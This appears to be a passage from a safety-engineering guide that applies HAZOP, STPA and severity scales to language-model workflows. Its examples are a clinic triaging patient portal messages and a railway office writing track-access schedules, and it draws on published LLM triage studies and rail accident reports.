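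Working forwards, the team notes that a routine message may wait two working days. The clinic closes at weekends, so a nurse may not open this one until Monday afternoon. Meanwhile, the emergency queue looks normal. A nurse who skims the routine queue on Friday would probably read the summary rather than the message, and the same model wrote that summary. If the model overlooked the last line both when it classified the message and when it summarised it, the two fields agree and the record looks sound.

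The portal's confirmation that a nurse will reply might lead the patient to think he can wait. If he is having a heart attack, he could die over the weekend. The worksheet therefore records that the outcome could be fatal and that no safeguard would reliably act before Monday.

### The ChatGPT Health test

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a consumer tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Clinicians wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as vital signs and laboratory values. The team produced 16 variants of each version by changing details such as the patient's race, sex and access to care, which gave 960 answers. The tool had to choose one of four levels of care: monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one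 within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department. Three physicians set the correct level, and in half the texts they accepted either of two neighbouring levels.

The tool chose care within 24 to 48 hours in 33 of the 64 answers (52%) where only the emergency department was correct. These 64 answers come from two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), and the asthma attack accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. The tool made no such error in 128 answers in a further test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reaction. The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often the tool would miss emergencies in general.

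The result is more useful for defining a class of deviation in which the model may set the urgency too low when the danger lies in how an illness is developing. In the asthma scenario, the tool identified slightly raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of poor breathing but then discounted it, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

The test also supports a class for reassurance in the source text. In the borderline scenarios, the recommended level shifted in 13.3% of answers when the scenario included a remark from family or friends playing down the symptoms, compared with 3.3% when it did not. About half of all the shifts were towards less urgent care, and most of the shifted answers stayed within the range the physicians accepted. A clinic could test its own model by adding "my husband says it's nothing" to a set of messages and comparing the answers with and without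 it.

### The effect of the answer format

The ChatGPT Health test required the tool to give its triage level as a single letter. According to the paper's supplement, the prompt also told the tool to choose a letter even if it would normally ask questions first. Other researchers have examined how much this format contributed to the errors.

In the asthma scenario, requiring a letter as the answer contributed a great deal to some models' failures. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models recognised the emergency in 0% to 24% of attempts when they had to give a letter, and in every attempt when they could answer freely. Two Claude models did no worse when they had to give a letter.

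The effect can also reverse. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) describes a test of six models on all 60 original texts in four formats. Scores fell slightly when the texts were rewritten in a patient's voice and the models could answer freely. Scores were highest when the patient's wording was combined with a forced choice.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues also examined the internal activity of three small open models as they processed cases. From this activity, a simple classifier could predict with high accuracy whether a case was an emergency, whichever answer format followed. The signal was weaker at the point where the model chose its letter. This is consistent with a model representing the urgency but losing it in the final step, although the researchers do not rule out other explanations. The clinic's tests therefore need to cover the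 names and number of the urgency levels.

When one of these models could answer freely, its advice sometimes depended on a fact missing from the message. For a patient with high blood pressure, for example, its answer gave one reading that called for the emergency department and a lower one that called for a same-day clinic visit. An urgency field with three levels cannot record that answer. A fourth value, such as "nurse to decide now", would let the model mark the message as insufficient.

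### When a safety score hides under-triage

*IyàwóBench* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 200 synthetic fever cases based on statistics from 19 primary health centres in Nigeria. For each case, the models had to choose between referring the patient now (within an hour), referring them today, and treating them at the centre. The safety score was the share of the 100 emergencies for which a model did not choose treatment at the centre. All six models scored 100%.

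The score counted "refer today" as a safe answer for an emergency, and it also counted a missing answer as safe. Two models scored 100% even though they almost never gave a level that the software could read and had only three correct answers between them in 400 attempts. In the clinic, an unreadable answer is the "urgency: no" row of the table, and it could leave an emergency patient's message out of every queue.

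*IyawoBench v2.0* (Gabriel and Olawuyi, 2026) tested three models on the same cases and counted an emergency as recognised only if the model chose "refer now". Two models still recognised all 100 emergencies. Llama 3.1 8B, a small and now old model, chose "refer today" for 77 of them, a delay that could kill a patient with meningitis or sepsis. The counts in the table are calculated from the paper's percentages.

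| Model | "Now" cases rated too low | "Today" cases rated too low | "Today" cases rated too high | "Treat here" cases rated too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 100 | 4 of 60 | 51 of 60 | 19 of 40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 of 100 | 21 of 60 | 34 of 60 | 9 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77 of 100 | 29 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 2 of 40 |

Llama 3.3 70B had the best overall accuracy, at 68%, but it rated 21 patients who needed referral that day as treatable at the centre. Claude Sonnet 4.6 underestimated urgency only four times but overestimated it 70 times. A clinic therefore needs the whole table for its own urgency levels, because a single score can hide either kind of error.

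The benchmark has weaknesses. One author set all the correct levels without a panel of physicians. He also founded Iyawo, a clinical product that uses a Claude model. The cases cover only fever, and they include measurements, such as oxygen saturation, that portal messages rarely contain.

### Newer models, confidence and comparison with people

More recent models also under-triage. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports a test on respiratory questions in which each model gave 50 answers to high-risk cases. ChatGPT-5.5 set the urgency too low in 4 of its answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. With so few answers, the true rates could be considerably higher or lower.

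Asking the model how confident it is and sending uncertain cases to a nurse may not catch these errors. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), 95.6% of the chatbots' confidence ratings were "high", including those for all 23 emergencies they under-triaged, so this check would have missed all 23.

People also disagree about urgency. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, nurses chose the same triage level as physicians for 53.1% of patients, ChatGPT 4o for 76.1% and Grok 3 for 47.0%. The study measures agreement with physicians, whose choices it treats as correct, so it does not show which errors harmed anyone. Still, the results show that a clinic should measure its current process before it judges a model against a standard of no errors.

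*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with ten physicians on three yes-or-no decisions: whether a patient can manage at home, whether they need a visit, and whether they need a test or referral. The correct answer for each case was the majority vote of three physicians on the original text. GPT-4o scored 91.7% and the physicians scored 90.5%, even though the physicians' own votes set the correct answers.

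The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite the texts with a different or unstated gender, or in a more emotional or hesitant tone. The emotional version lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10 percentage points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 16. Some rewrites may have changed the medical content, so the researchers repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority decision stayed the same. GPT-4o still lost an average of 3.6 points across all the rewrites, while DeepSeek-R1-32B lost 14.2 and MedGemma-27B lost 1.3. All five models are old, but the clinic can use the experiment to add another deviation class to its tests, a change of urgency caused by the patient's tone.

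### Triage as a decision with unequal costs

A model may assign a low urgency level because it fails to identify that the patient could be seriously ill, or because it identifies the possibility but rates it too unlikely to justify an emergency. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed the ChatGPT Health cases to separate these two causes.

Their method starts from a standard result in decision theory. Let p be the probability that a patient needs emergency care, M the loss from missing an emergency and F the loss from a false alarm. Leaving the patient out of the emergency queue has an expected loss of p × M, and putting the patient in has an expected loss of (1 − p) × F. The emergency queue is better when p is greater than F / (F + M). If a missed emergency is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. If the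 two are equally bad, it is 50%.

The researchers asked six models, each at three levels of reasoning effort, for the probability that a patient needed emergency care and, in separate queries, for a recommendation. They could use the two sets of answers to calculate how serious a missed emergency would have to be, relative to an unnecessary referral, to best explain each model's choices. They also tried prompts that stated a ratio in ordinary language, for example that missing an emergency is ten times as serious as an unnecessary referral.

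The main analysis covered 576 of the original texts, with the same 64 emergency variants. The models ranked patients well. The area under the curve, which would be 1 if every emergency received a higher probability than every other case and 0.5 for random guesses, was between 0.95 and 0.99. Their default decisions differed much more:

- ChatGPT Health had caught about 48% of the emergencies, with false alarms in about 10% of the other cases.
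- GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Fable 5 caught 94% to 100%, with false alarms in 12% to 28%.
- GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind ChatGPT Health, caught roughly 50% more emergencies when the prompt gave a ratio of five or ten, without additional false alarms.

Yamin and colleagues conclude that an unstated preference against over-referral explains much of the under-triage. In a HAZOP worksheet, this adds a cause outside the model, which is that the clinic never decided how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one missed emergency.

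The explanation is incomplete. At the same number of false alarms, using GPT-5-mini's probabilities could have caught more emergencies than ChatGPT Health did, and the researchers could not examine the original product. The 64 emergencies come from only two scenarios, so near-perfect ranking on them proves little. On a broader set of 1,248 texts, where borderline cases between urgent and emergency care counted as emergencies, the area under the curve fell to between 0.88 and 0.94.

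Stating the costs worked better for some models than others. It had little effect on GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models when they ran with little or no reasoning, and it shifted the Claude models in the right direction but by less than the prompt required. Most models' probabilities were also poorly calibrated, so an estimate of 9% did not mean that nine in a hundred such cases were emergencies. The paper therefore suggests that a hospital could review a modest sample of its own cases and choose the threshold that works best on them.

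### Information the patient leaves out

The tests so far give the model the facts it needs, but portal messages often leave some out. Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, argue that this is the central danger in letting models triage patients without a clinician. They describe a woman who reports a headache that began the day before. She does not mention that it peaked within seconds or that it is the worst of her life, both of which suggest bleeding around the brain. The model interprets everything she wrote correctly, but assigns her to routine follow-up without asking how quickly the headache came on or how severe it was.

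The paper calls the missing skill "reasoning from silence", which means recognising that a patient may have a symptom that went unmentioned because nobody asked about it. A clinician given a sparse patient history considers more diagnoses, investigates sooner and asks questions. The paper argues that models learn to continue a text from what it contains and to give answers that people find helpful, and that neither objective makes them treat missing information as a warning.

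As evidence, the paper cites a test with 1,000 simulated headache consultations. A model indicated that it could not yet decide in 5.2% of cases when it had a complete history, and in only 13.8% when it had 20% of one. The paper also cites a trial with 1,298 members of the public. Models identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of scenarios when given the full description, but in fewer than 34.5% when participants described the problem themselves.

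This evidence concerns behaviour and does not establish that the training objective causes it. Yamin and colleagues' results also show that many models can give more weight to a missed emergency when the prompt tells them to. But the models received curated descriptions, so the results do not show whether a model that applies the right cost ratio would also detect that a decisive fact is missing.

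Telling a model to ask more questions is also not enough. Sivanathan and colleagues cite one study in which prompting a model to gather more patient history lowered diagnostic accuracy by up to 11.3%, and another in which a systematic symptom interview did better than a user-led conversation.

The clinic can deal with this in its HAZOP by applying the guide words to the source text as well as the output record. "Part of" then means a message without the onset, severity or course of a symptom. The model processes each message once and cannot get missing details from the patient. The clinic could instead use the portal to ask every patient with a headache how quickly it started, or have a nurse call whenever that detail is missing.

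### Over-triage

Over-triage harms other patients, though it looks safe because the over-triaged patient gets help sooner than necessary. Wong and Wong (2026) note in *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* that giving patients unnecessary priority worsens crowding in emergency departments.

Suppose, as a rough example, that 100 messages reach the clinic overnight and two of them are emergencies. If the model recognises both and raises false alarms for 12% to 28% of the rest, as the three models with high detection rates did in Yamin and colleagues' test, the nurse finds 14 to 29 messages in the emergency queue. At six minutes each, the last message waits well over an hour at the lower rate and almost three hours at the higher. That message could be a real emergency, so a patient could wait too long even though the model rated the message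 correctly.

For this reason a fixed cost ratio is only an approximation. One false alarm on a quiet morning takes six minutes, while the twentieth on a busy morning delays every patient behind it. Staff may also adapt to false alarms. If only two of 29 "emergency" labels are correct, nurses have reason to open such messages less promptly, and the label stops helping the patients who need it.

Over-triage can look harmless in a test where many of the cases are emergencies. Half the cases in *IyawoBench v2.0* were emergencies, as were 25 of the 50 in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, where six models reached an overall accuracy of 89.11%. A rule that sends everyone to the emergency department would score 50% on either set. If only two of 100 messages were emergencies, the same rule would score 2%.

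The error rate also depends on what information the model receives. Given only symptoms and history, ChatGPT Health rated 95.3% of the non-urgent cases too high, mostly by one level, and rated none of them as emergencies. When it also had examination and test results, it rated 34.4% too high. The clinic's patients don't send laboratory values or examination findings, so its team can expect a rate closer to 95.3% if its model behaves similarly.

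### What a study of single fields can miss

HAZOP examines one deviation of one field at a time, so it thoroughly covers errors such as an urgency level that is too low but is much weaker for two other kinds of problem.

A single error can affect several fields together. The study lists "urgency: less" and "summary: part of" in separate rows, but the same overlooked sentence can cause both, as the message about the tight chest shows. The summary is therefore an unreliable safeguard for the urgency level, though a team may be tempted to enter it as one. For every safeguard, the team should check whether the cause of the deviation would disable it too.

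The other problem can occur without any deviation. Suppose a patient writes at 15:00 that she has had a fever for three days and can talk after 17:30, when she gets home from work. The model correctly sets the urgency to same day and the call-back time to 17:30, but the nurses leave at 17:00, so the patient gets no call that day.

A careful team might find this conflict when examining the call-back time, because the stated intent requires a time soon enough for the urgency. A hazard would be harder to find if its cause lay outside the record. For example, a second patient reports a mild headache in the morning, and the model correctly rates it routine. At noon she adds that she can no longer see properly, and the model correctly rates the new message as an emergency. But the portal files replies with the original message, so the new message goes into the routine queue. Applying guide words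 to either record would not reveal this hazard, because both records are correct. The team would have to trace the message from the patient to the nurse and identify the assumptions at each step about the one before it.

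## Finding hazards from the workflow, with an access schedule as the example

STPA is suited to hazards like the last one in the clinic, where the portal misfiled a message that the model had rated correctly. The analyst examines the commands in a workflow, the situations in which each command would be dangerous, and the information each command is based on.

In Leveson and Thomas's terms, a controller is anyone or anything that gives commands, such as a signaller or a piece of software. The commands act on a controlled process, such as the trains on a stretch of line, and feedback about the result returns to the controller. The controller uses this feedback to build a "process model", a picture of the current situation, and bases the next command on it. If the picture is wrong, a controller can give a dangerous command while working exactly as designed.

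An STPA has four steps. The team names the losses and hazards, draws the control structure, looks for unsafe commands, and works out how each command could arise.

### Losses and hazards

In the railway office, planners write the requests and a scheduler approves the model's entries. Each entry gives a line, a location, a date, and start and end times. On the night of the work, the person in charge of the crew phones the signaller, who blocks the line before the crew enters.

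The office wants to prevent death and injury, damage to trains or track, and disruption of the train service. Disruption belongs on the list because the train operators also have a stake in the system. The team identifies these hazards:

- H1: People are on a line that is open to trains.
- H2: A train is approaching track that is obstructed or partly dismantled.
- H3: A line is closed to trains although no crew needs it.

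The team then inverts each hazard to get a safety constraint. H1 becomes "nobody may be on a line that is open to trains". Leveson and Thomas add a second type of constraint for when the hazard occurs anyway, such as "if people are on an open line, someone must find out and protect them before a train arrives". They advise against naming a particular device or procedure at this stage, because the team may then overlook a better solution.

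H1 killed two track workers at Margam in South Wales on 3 July 2019. A passenger train travelling at about 50 mph struck them and came very close to hitting a third, according to RAIB's *Report 11/2020* (2020). The planning documents scheduled the work for 12:30, when the line was due to close. AOL's *Fatal track work 'was due to start after line closure'* (2019) reports that the six workers began at about 8:50, and that many people at the depot believed there was "no need to wait" for the closure. BBC's *Margam rail workers' deaths* adds that the site had no formally appointed lookouts.

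The planning at Margam had gone wrong too. According to Network Rail's *Margam East Jn* (2020), the planners prepared the safe work pack without the person who would be in charge of the job. The worker meant to control safety at the junction challenged the pack's accuracy and declined the role.

No language model was involved in this case or at Bookham Tunnel. Both cases show how serious the consequences can be when a schedule is wrong or a crew does not follow it, but they can't be used to estimate how often a model would write a wrong schedule.

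In a statement published with RAIB's *Report 07/2026* (2026), the chief inspector of rail accidents said that track work had become statistically safer as the railway moved away from unassisted lookouts. He added that safety now depends heavily on every worker knowing which lines are blocked and when, and where the safe area ends. In the railway office, the model writes these details.

### The control structure

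The team next sets out who commands what, and what feedback returns.

| Controller | Commands | Feedback and other information |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | Requests, changes or withdraws access | A notice that the scheduler has approved the request |
| Model | Writes the entry | The text of the request, and nothing after the entry is written |
| Scheduler | Approves, returns or cancels the entry | The entry, with the request behind a link |
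| Signaller | Blocks and reopens the line | A printed list of the night's entries, the positions of trains, calls from the crew |
| Person in charge | Sends the crew onto the track and calls it off | A copy of the entry, the planner's briefing, calls with the signaller, the view on site |

It is debatable whether the model is a controller. The model has no authority over the signaller, but the values it writes determine which line the signaller blocks. A team could equally draw the entry as information passed between people. Leveson and Thomas say that such choices rarely change the result, because the last step of the analysis also covers information that is missing, late or wrong.

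A command in the table may still go unheeded, like the planned start time at Margam.

The table already shows two weaknesses. The planner is the only person who knows for certain what the request meant, but is told only that the scheduler has approved it, and so has no chance to notice a wrong date.

The other weakness is that the signaller and the person in charge hold copies of the same entry, so the copies will match when they compare them over the phone, even if the entry is wrong. RAIB's *Near miss with track workers at Bookham Tunnel, Surrey* (2026) describes such a call. The person in charge said the team was at Bookham, but asked for the Down Portsmouth line, which runs through the other tunnel, and gave the booking's reference number. The signaller found the booking and later read out the signals and points that marked the ends of the blocked stretch. These details matched the crew's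 form because both forms came from the same faulty plan.

The signaller had information about where the team was. A few minutes earlier, one of the workers had tested a telephone at the tunnel, and the call had made a button with the tunnel's name flash on the signaller's panel. But the signaller was also handling calls about four other closures. According to RAIB, the main check at busy times was whether the caller's details matched the paperwork. The railway's Rule Book required the signaller and the caller to mention the location of the work, but it didn't require the signaller to establish where the caller was in relation to the blocked line. In STPA terms, correct feedback reached the controller but did not change the controller's understanding of the situation.

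### Unsafe commands

A command can be unsafe in four ways. A controller may fail to give it when it is needed, give it when it would be dangerous, or give it too early, too late or out of order. If the command has a duration, the controller may also stop it too soon or continue it too long. The table applies these possibilities to four commands.

| Command | Not given | Given when unsafe | Too early, too late or out of order | Stopped too soon or continued too long |
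|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes an entry | No new entry after the planner moves the work to another line (H1) | The entry has the wrong line, place, date or times (H1, H2, H3) | A changed entry appears after the signaller has printed the list (H1) | Does not apply |
| Scheduler approves an entry | No approval, although the crew has heard that the job is on (H1) | Approval of an entry that differs from the planned work (H1, H2, H3) | Approval before the planner has sent the final details (H1) | Does not apply |
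| Signaller blocks the line | The line stays open as the crew enters (H1) | The signaller blocks a line where nobody is working (H3) | The block begins after the crew has entered (H1) | The line reopens with people or equipment on it (H1, H2), or stays closed after they leave (H3) |
| Person in charge sends the crew in | The crew stays off a line that is closed for it (H3) | The crew enters an open line (H1) | The crew enters before the signaller confirms the block (H1) | The crew stays after the block has ended (H1) |

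Writing and approving an entry are single acts, so the last column does not apply to them. An end time that is too early belongs under "given when unsafe", because the command itself contains a wrong value. For commands that contain values, Leveson and Thomas ask the team to consider amounts that are too small or too large and directions that are wrong.

Approvals can happen in the wrong order. Network Rail found that at Margam, a manager authorised the safe work pack before the person in charge had verified it.

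For the full analysis, the team rewrites each unsafe command to state the controller, the type of error, the command, the situation and the hazard. For example, "the model writes an entry for Saturday when the crew will work on Sunday, which can lead to H1". The situation must describe what is actually true, such as the day the crew will work. "When the model misreads the request" would be a cause, and including it would keep the team from looking for other causes of the same wrong date.

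An unsafe command stays on the list even if a safeguard exists. The scheduler may well notice a wrong line, but an analyst using STPA assumes the worst case, in which nobody does. A later section covers how often reviewers miss such errors.

Leveson and Thomas state that the four types are provably complete, but the team still has to think of the situations in which a command would be dangerous, and it can overlook some of them.

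### "Saturday night, 00:30"

In the last step, the team traces what could cause each unsafe command. A controller may break down, follow a poor rule, act on a bad command from someone else or be wrong about the situation. The team also considers safe commands that nobody carries out properly. Leveson and Thomas recommend writing each cause as part of a complete scenario, because a list of single factors, such as "phone engaged" or "wrong date", can hide how they combine.

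Suppose a planner requests the down line for "Saturday night, 00:30 to 04:00". The crew will start at 00:30 on Sunday 15 November. The model copies the weekday and time from the request and writes "Saturday 14 November, 00:30". The scheduler compares this with the request and finds "Saturday" and "00:30" in both.

In the early hours of Saturday, the signaller keeps the line available for a crew that never calls. The crew arrives a night later because the person in charge has a copy of the entry, which says "Saturday, 00:30, approved", and took it to mean Saturday night. A different signaller is now on duty, and the job is not on their list.

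If the person in charge gets through on the phone, the signaller will probably find no booking, and the crew will go home or wait for a new arrangement. But the signaller may be too busy to answer, as happened with the first call from Bookham Tunnel. The crew has to finish by four, and everyone knows that the last passenger train has gone, so they start without the call while a freight train is approaching.

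The wrong date removes the planned closure but does not by itself put anyone on the track. The crew's safety then depends on one phone call and on their willingness to wait for it. At Margam, a crew went onto an open line because of a shared belief that waiting was unnecessary, even though the planned time was right.

### The late amendment

On Monday morning, the scheduler approves an entry for the down line, from 23:00 on Tuesday to 04:00. In the afternoon, the planner replies to the original email: "Change of plan, we need the up line, and not before 01:00. Rest as before." The old request remains below the reply.

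The model processes the whole thread and writes an entry with the new start time and the old line. Every value in this entry appears in the source text. The scheduler sees that the start time has changed as requested and approves the new version. The planner receives notice that the amendment went through and tells the person in charge to work on the up line.

On the night, the signaller's list and the crew's copy both name the down line, and the two sides agree on the reference number and the times. The signaller blocks the down line, but the crew walks onto the up line, as the planner told it to. The person in charge could catch the error by reading the form carefully, but the one at Bookham twice asked for the wrong line by name without noticing.

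The same amendment can cause harm even if the model gets it right. If the corrected entry appears an hour after the signaller has printed the list, the signaller has the old version while the crew has the new one. RAIB's *Near miss with track workers at Morton Junction, 27 November 2024* (2025) includes the lessons that planners must clearly tell the person in charge about changes to the documents, and that the person in charge must check that they have the correct pack.

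An office should expect changes of this sort. RAIB's *Report 07/2017* (2017) analysed a sample of near misses with track workers and found that in more than half, the circumstances on site had changed from those in the plan.

### Two documents for one job

The office might also have the model draft a briefing sheet for the crew. A planner asks for "the line next to the depot". In one run the model writes "up line" in the schedule entry, and in another it writes "down line" on the briefing sheet. Each document looks complete. The signaller blocks the up line, and the crew goes to the down line.

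Network Rail's *Protection for ballast works* describes a similar conflict between two forms that people had prepared, one setting out the safe system of work and the other for the line blockage. The first form had the right location, but the person who arranged the protection had no copy of it and blocked the wrong line.

Checks on site may not reveal the mismatch, because they can confirm the place of work without confirming the protection. Near Dundee in July 2018, the person in charge used photographs and a bridge number to check that he was in the right place. The planned protection was at a different location, but according to RAIB, the document with the photographs contained no information about the line blockage.

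A workflow can also fail after the office has produced a correct schedule. Near Euxton Junction, the worker in charge of site safety misidentified which line was closed, and his colleague did not challenge the error during the briefing. The Construction Index's *Track worker in near miss with train* reports that the train was travelling at 110 mph. A member of the public shouted a warning from a footbridge, the driver sounded the horn, and the worker reached safety about two seconds before the train arrived. RAIB describes another case in which a worker in the same role looked up the wrong equipment cabinet before leaving the depot and set off with a mistaken idea of where the job was.

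In such cases, all the documents would pass a test of the model's accuracy. The team can still reduce the risk by changing the record's content, for example by including a landmark that the crew can recognise from the track.

### From scenarios to safety constraints

The team turns the unsafe commands and scenarios into constraints. It can now also consider specific ways to meet them.

| Problem | Safety constraint | A possible way to meet it |
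|---|---|---|
| Wrong date for night work | If a request allows two dates, the scheduler must not approve an entry until the planner has chosen one | The software displays "night of Saturday 14 to Sunday 15 November, starting on Sunday at 00:30" and asks the planner to confirm |
| Old and new values in one entry | An entry must not combine two versions of a request unless the planner has confirmed every field | An amendment suspends the old entry, and the planner fills in a complete new request |
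| Amendment after the list is printed | The signaller and the crew must have the same version before the crew enters | Each version gets a new reference number, and the signaller looks it up in the live schedule |
| Conflicting documents | The crew's briefing sheet and the signaller's list must name the same line and place | Ordinary software copies both from the approved entry |
| Crew at a different place from the block | The signaller must know where the crew is before giving permission to enter | The person in charge reads out a nearby signal number, and the signaller finds it on the panel |
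| Line reopened too soon | The signaller must not reopen the line until all people and equipment are clear | The signaller waits for the person in charge to call, even if the scheduled end time has passed |

Only the first two constraints deal mainly with how the model interprets a request. The others would be useful even in an office where people write every entry by hand.

The last constraint also covers requests such as "finish at 04:00, maybe 05:00 if the welding takes longer". A model might enter 04:00 and leave out the possible later finish. A train could then approach a gap in the rail if the signaller reopens the line at the scheduled time, whereas the wrong end time causes a delay at most if the signaller waits for the crew to finish.

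Each new measure adds commands and feedback, so the team has to analyse it too. The reference number shows that two people have the same version, but at Bookham the numbers matched even though the version was wrong. The crew's position must therefore come from something outside the schedule, such as a sign beside the track.

Diagrams are another option, but they help only if the crew compares them with the surroundings. RAIB's *Near miss with track workers at Browney Curve* refers to an earlier recommendation that Network Rail consider using more diagrams in its safety notices for track workers. At Bookham, however, the person in charge had received a sheet with a diagram of the blocked stretch and still missed the error.

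Requests for confirmation can also become a burden. The planning software at Bookham let the planner and the person in charge comment on a pack while it was being prepared. The planner did not use this function for this pack because of the number of plans and the emails the function generated. The railway office would probably do better to ask planners about ambiguous dates than to make them confirm every entry.

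### How far to trust the result

Leveson and Thomas report that, in many comparisons with HAZOP, FMECA and other older methods, STPA found every causal scenario the other methods found, at a much lower cost. They say it also found many more scenarios that involved software or had no failed component. Leveson developed STPA, and the handbook gives no figures for these comparisons, so an office should not assume the same advantage for its own workflow.

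The search for scenarios is the hardest part to check, because it has no natural end. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal procedure to help new practitioners who get stuck and to give reviewers a way to find gaps. Even so, the analysis can only cover the workflow the team has drawn. If nobody mentions that the signaller works from a printed list, the team may never consider the late amendment.

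A team can use STPA and guide words together. In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) used both to analyse a robot that holds patients in position for breast X-rays. They used a software version of HAZOP to look for technical and procedural deviations, and STPA to look for unsafe commands that arose from the interaction between people and the robot. Many of the hazards came from actions at the wrong moment or misunderstandings about the robot's state, and involved no broken component.

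In the railway office, guide words would help find a missing end time more quickly, but STPA is better suited to amendments, printed lists and phone calls, where the danger depends on what several people know at the same time. STPA does not estimate how likely each scenario is.

### What a review of the model overlooks

Hong and colleagues argue that reviews of machine-learning software tend to focus too much on the model's errors and biases and overlook trend monitoring, human oversight, the user interface and safeguards around the model. They apply a modified STPA to the trail-recommendation application mentioned earlier, which runs inside ChatGPT and had few controls apart from its prompt and ChatGPT's own protections.

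The researchers changed the method in two main ways. First, they included groups that a safety analysis would often leave out, such as local businesses and the organisations that manage the trails. This gave them 20 stakeholder groups and 145 possible losses, many much milder than an injury. Second, because the application had hardly any control structure to analyse, they used the second step of the method to design one. For each hazard, they looked for ways to prevent it, make it rarer, make it less likely to cause a loss or limit the damage. They then tested the new controls for unsafe commands.

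One of these controls was a dashboard for monitoring the system. The researchers found that nothing ensured an operator would look at it regularly, recognise a problem and keep paying attention after many notifications. They added automatic alerts, a process for removing false ones and a person to check in with the operator every month. Testing the model could not have revealed this weakness, because the weakness does not depend on the model's answers.

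They also treated changing the model or its prompt as a potentially unsafe command. Data scientists might upgrade too early because they trust the new version without checking how it works with the rest of the system, or too late because they are overwhelmed with data. The railway office should therefore add whoever maintains the model to its control structure. For example, a prompt changed on Friday afternoon could alter how the model interprets "Saturday night" just before a busy weekend of engineering work.

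The paper supports its argument with a single example. The researchers did not have a second team review the same application with a model-centred method, so they cannot say how many of these problems such a review would have missed. They also found that the analysis quickly became unmanageable as the scope grew, so an office whose main concern is people on open lines has good reason to keep its list of losses short.

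Language models can also help with the analysis itself. Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o to suggest stakeholders, losses, hazards and controls, and the hazard step took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. The model helped them work through checklists and broaden the search, and the systematic analysis turned up hazards they would not have expected, such as recommendations for trails in ecologically sensitive areas. People still had to decide which suggestions mattered. The researchers warn against over-reliance and against superficial work by developers without safety training, but they did not measure either. Analysts may well anchor on a model's list, because a long, fluent list looks complete and reviewing it keeps their attention on the items already there. A hazard that depends on a local habit, such as printing the signaller's list at six in the evening, will be missing unless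 someone has told the model about the habit. It is therefore safer for the team to draw the control structure and list the unsafe commands itself before asking a model for additions.

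## Grading how severe a hazard is

A HAZOP or an STPA can leave a team with dozens of hazards and no order in which to deal with them. A severity scale, which is a short list of named grades, each with a description of the harm it covers, helps to sort them.

Health services in the Australian state of Victoria give each clinical incident one of four severity ratings, from "severe" to "no harm". According to the Victorian Agency for Health Information's *Clinical Incident Severity Rating (ISR) Model* (2025), the rating determines the minimum level of review and action, but a health service may do more.

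On European railways, a severity grade can determine how often a piece of equipment may fail. A guide by the European Union Agency for Railways (2022) covers technical failures that could lead directly to a fatal accident. If the accident would be "catastrophic", which typically means that it affects a large number of people and kills several, the target is at most one failure in a billion operating hours. If it would be "critical", which typically means that it affects very few people and kills at least one, the target is one failure in ten million hours, a rate a hundred times higher.

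The railway office can use these classes but not the numerical targets. The guide applies the targets to random hardware failures and treats software integrity as unquantifiable, so nobody could use them to show that a language model is safe enough.

### Two scales side by side

Asgari and colleagues graded the possible harm from errors in clinical notes on five levels: minor, significant, considerable, major and catastrophic. The NHS publishes the same scale among its standards. The US Department of Defense uses four categories: negligible, marginal, critical and catastrophic. The definitions below come from the 2012 text of its standard, MIL-STD-882E. An amended edition followed in September 2023, according to GlobalSpec's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023).

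| Outcome | Five-level scale, one patient | Five-level scale, several patients | Military scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | Major | Catastrophic | Catastrophic |
| Permanent, life-changing incapacity | Major | Catastrophic | Catastrophic if the disability is total, critical if it is partial |
| Severe injury, slow recovery | Major | Catastrophic | Critical if at least three people may need hospital treatment, otherwise usually marginal |
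| Severe injury, quick recovery | Considerable | Major | As in the row above |
| Severe psychological trauma | Considerable | Major | Not named |
| Minor injury, slow recovery | Significant | Considerable | Marginal if it costs a working day, otherwise negligible |
| Minor injury, quick recovery | Minor | Significant | As in the row above |
| Inconvenience or minor upset | Minor | Significant | Not named |

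On the five-level scale, harm to several patients is always one level higher than the same harm to one. The military scale has no such rule, and the number of people harmed matters only in its criterion of three people in hospital. It also covers financial loss and environmental damage, and puts a loss of $10 million or more in the same category as a death. Some of its measures suit a clinic badly. For example, it counts lost working days, which don't apply to a retired patient.

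### The same hazards on each scale

The next table grades four hazards from the clinic and the railway office on both scales, and adds the European railway classes where they fit.

| Hazard | Worst credible outcome | Five-level scale | Military scale | European railway class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An emergency patient is waiting in the routine queue | The patient dies | Major | Catastrophic | Does not apply |
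| A routine patient is in the emergency department | A lost night and some worry | Minor | Negligible | Does not apply |
| One worker is on an open line | The worker dies | Major | Catastrophic | Critical |
| A crew is on an open line | Several workers die | Catastrophic | Catastrophic | Critical, if a crew is "a very small number of people" |

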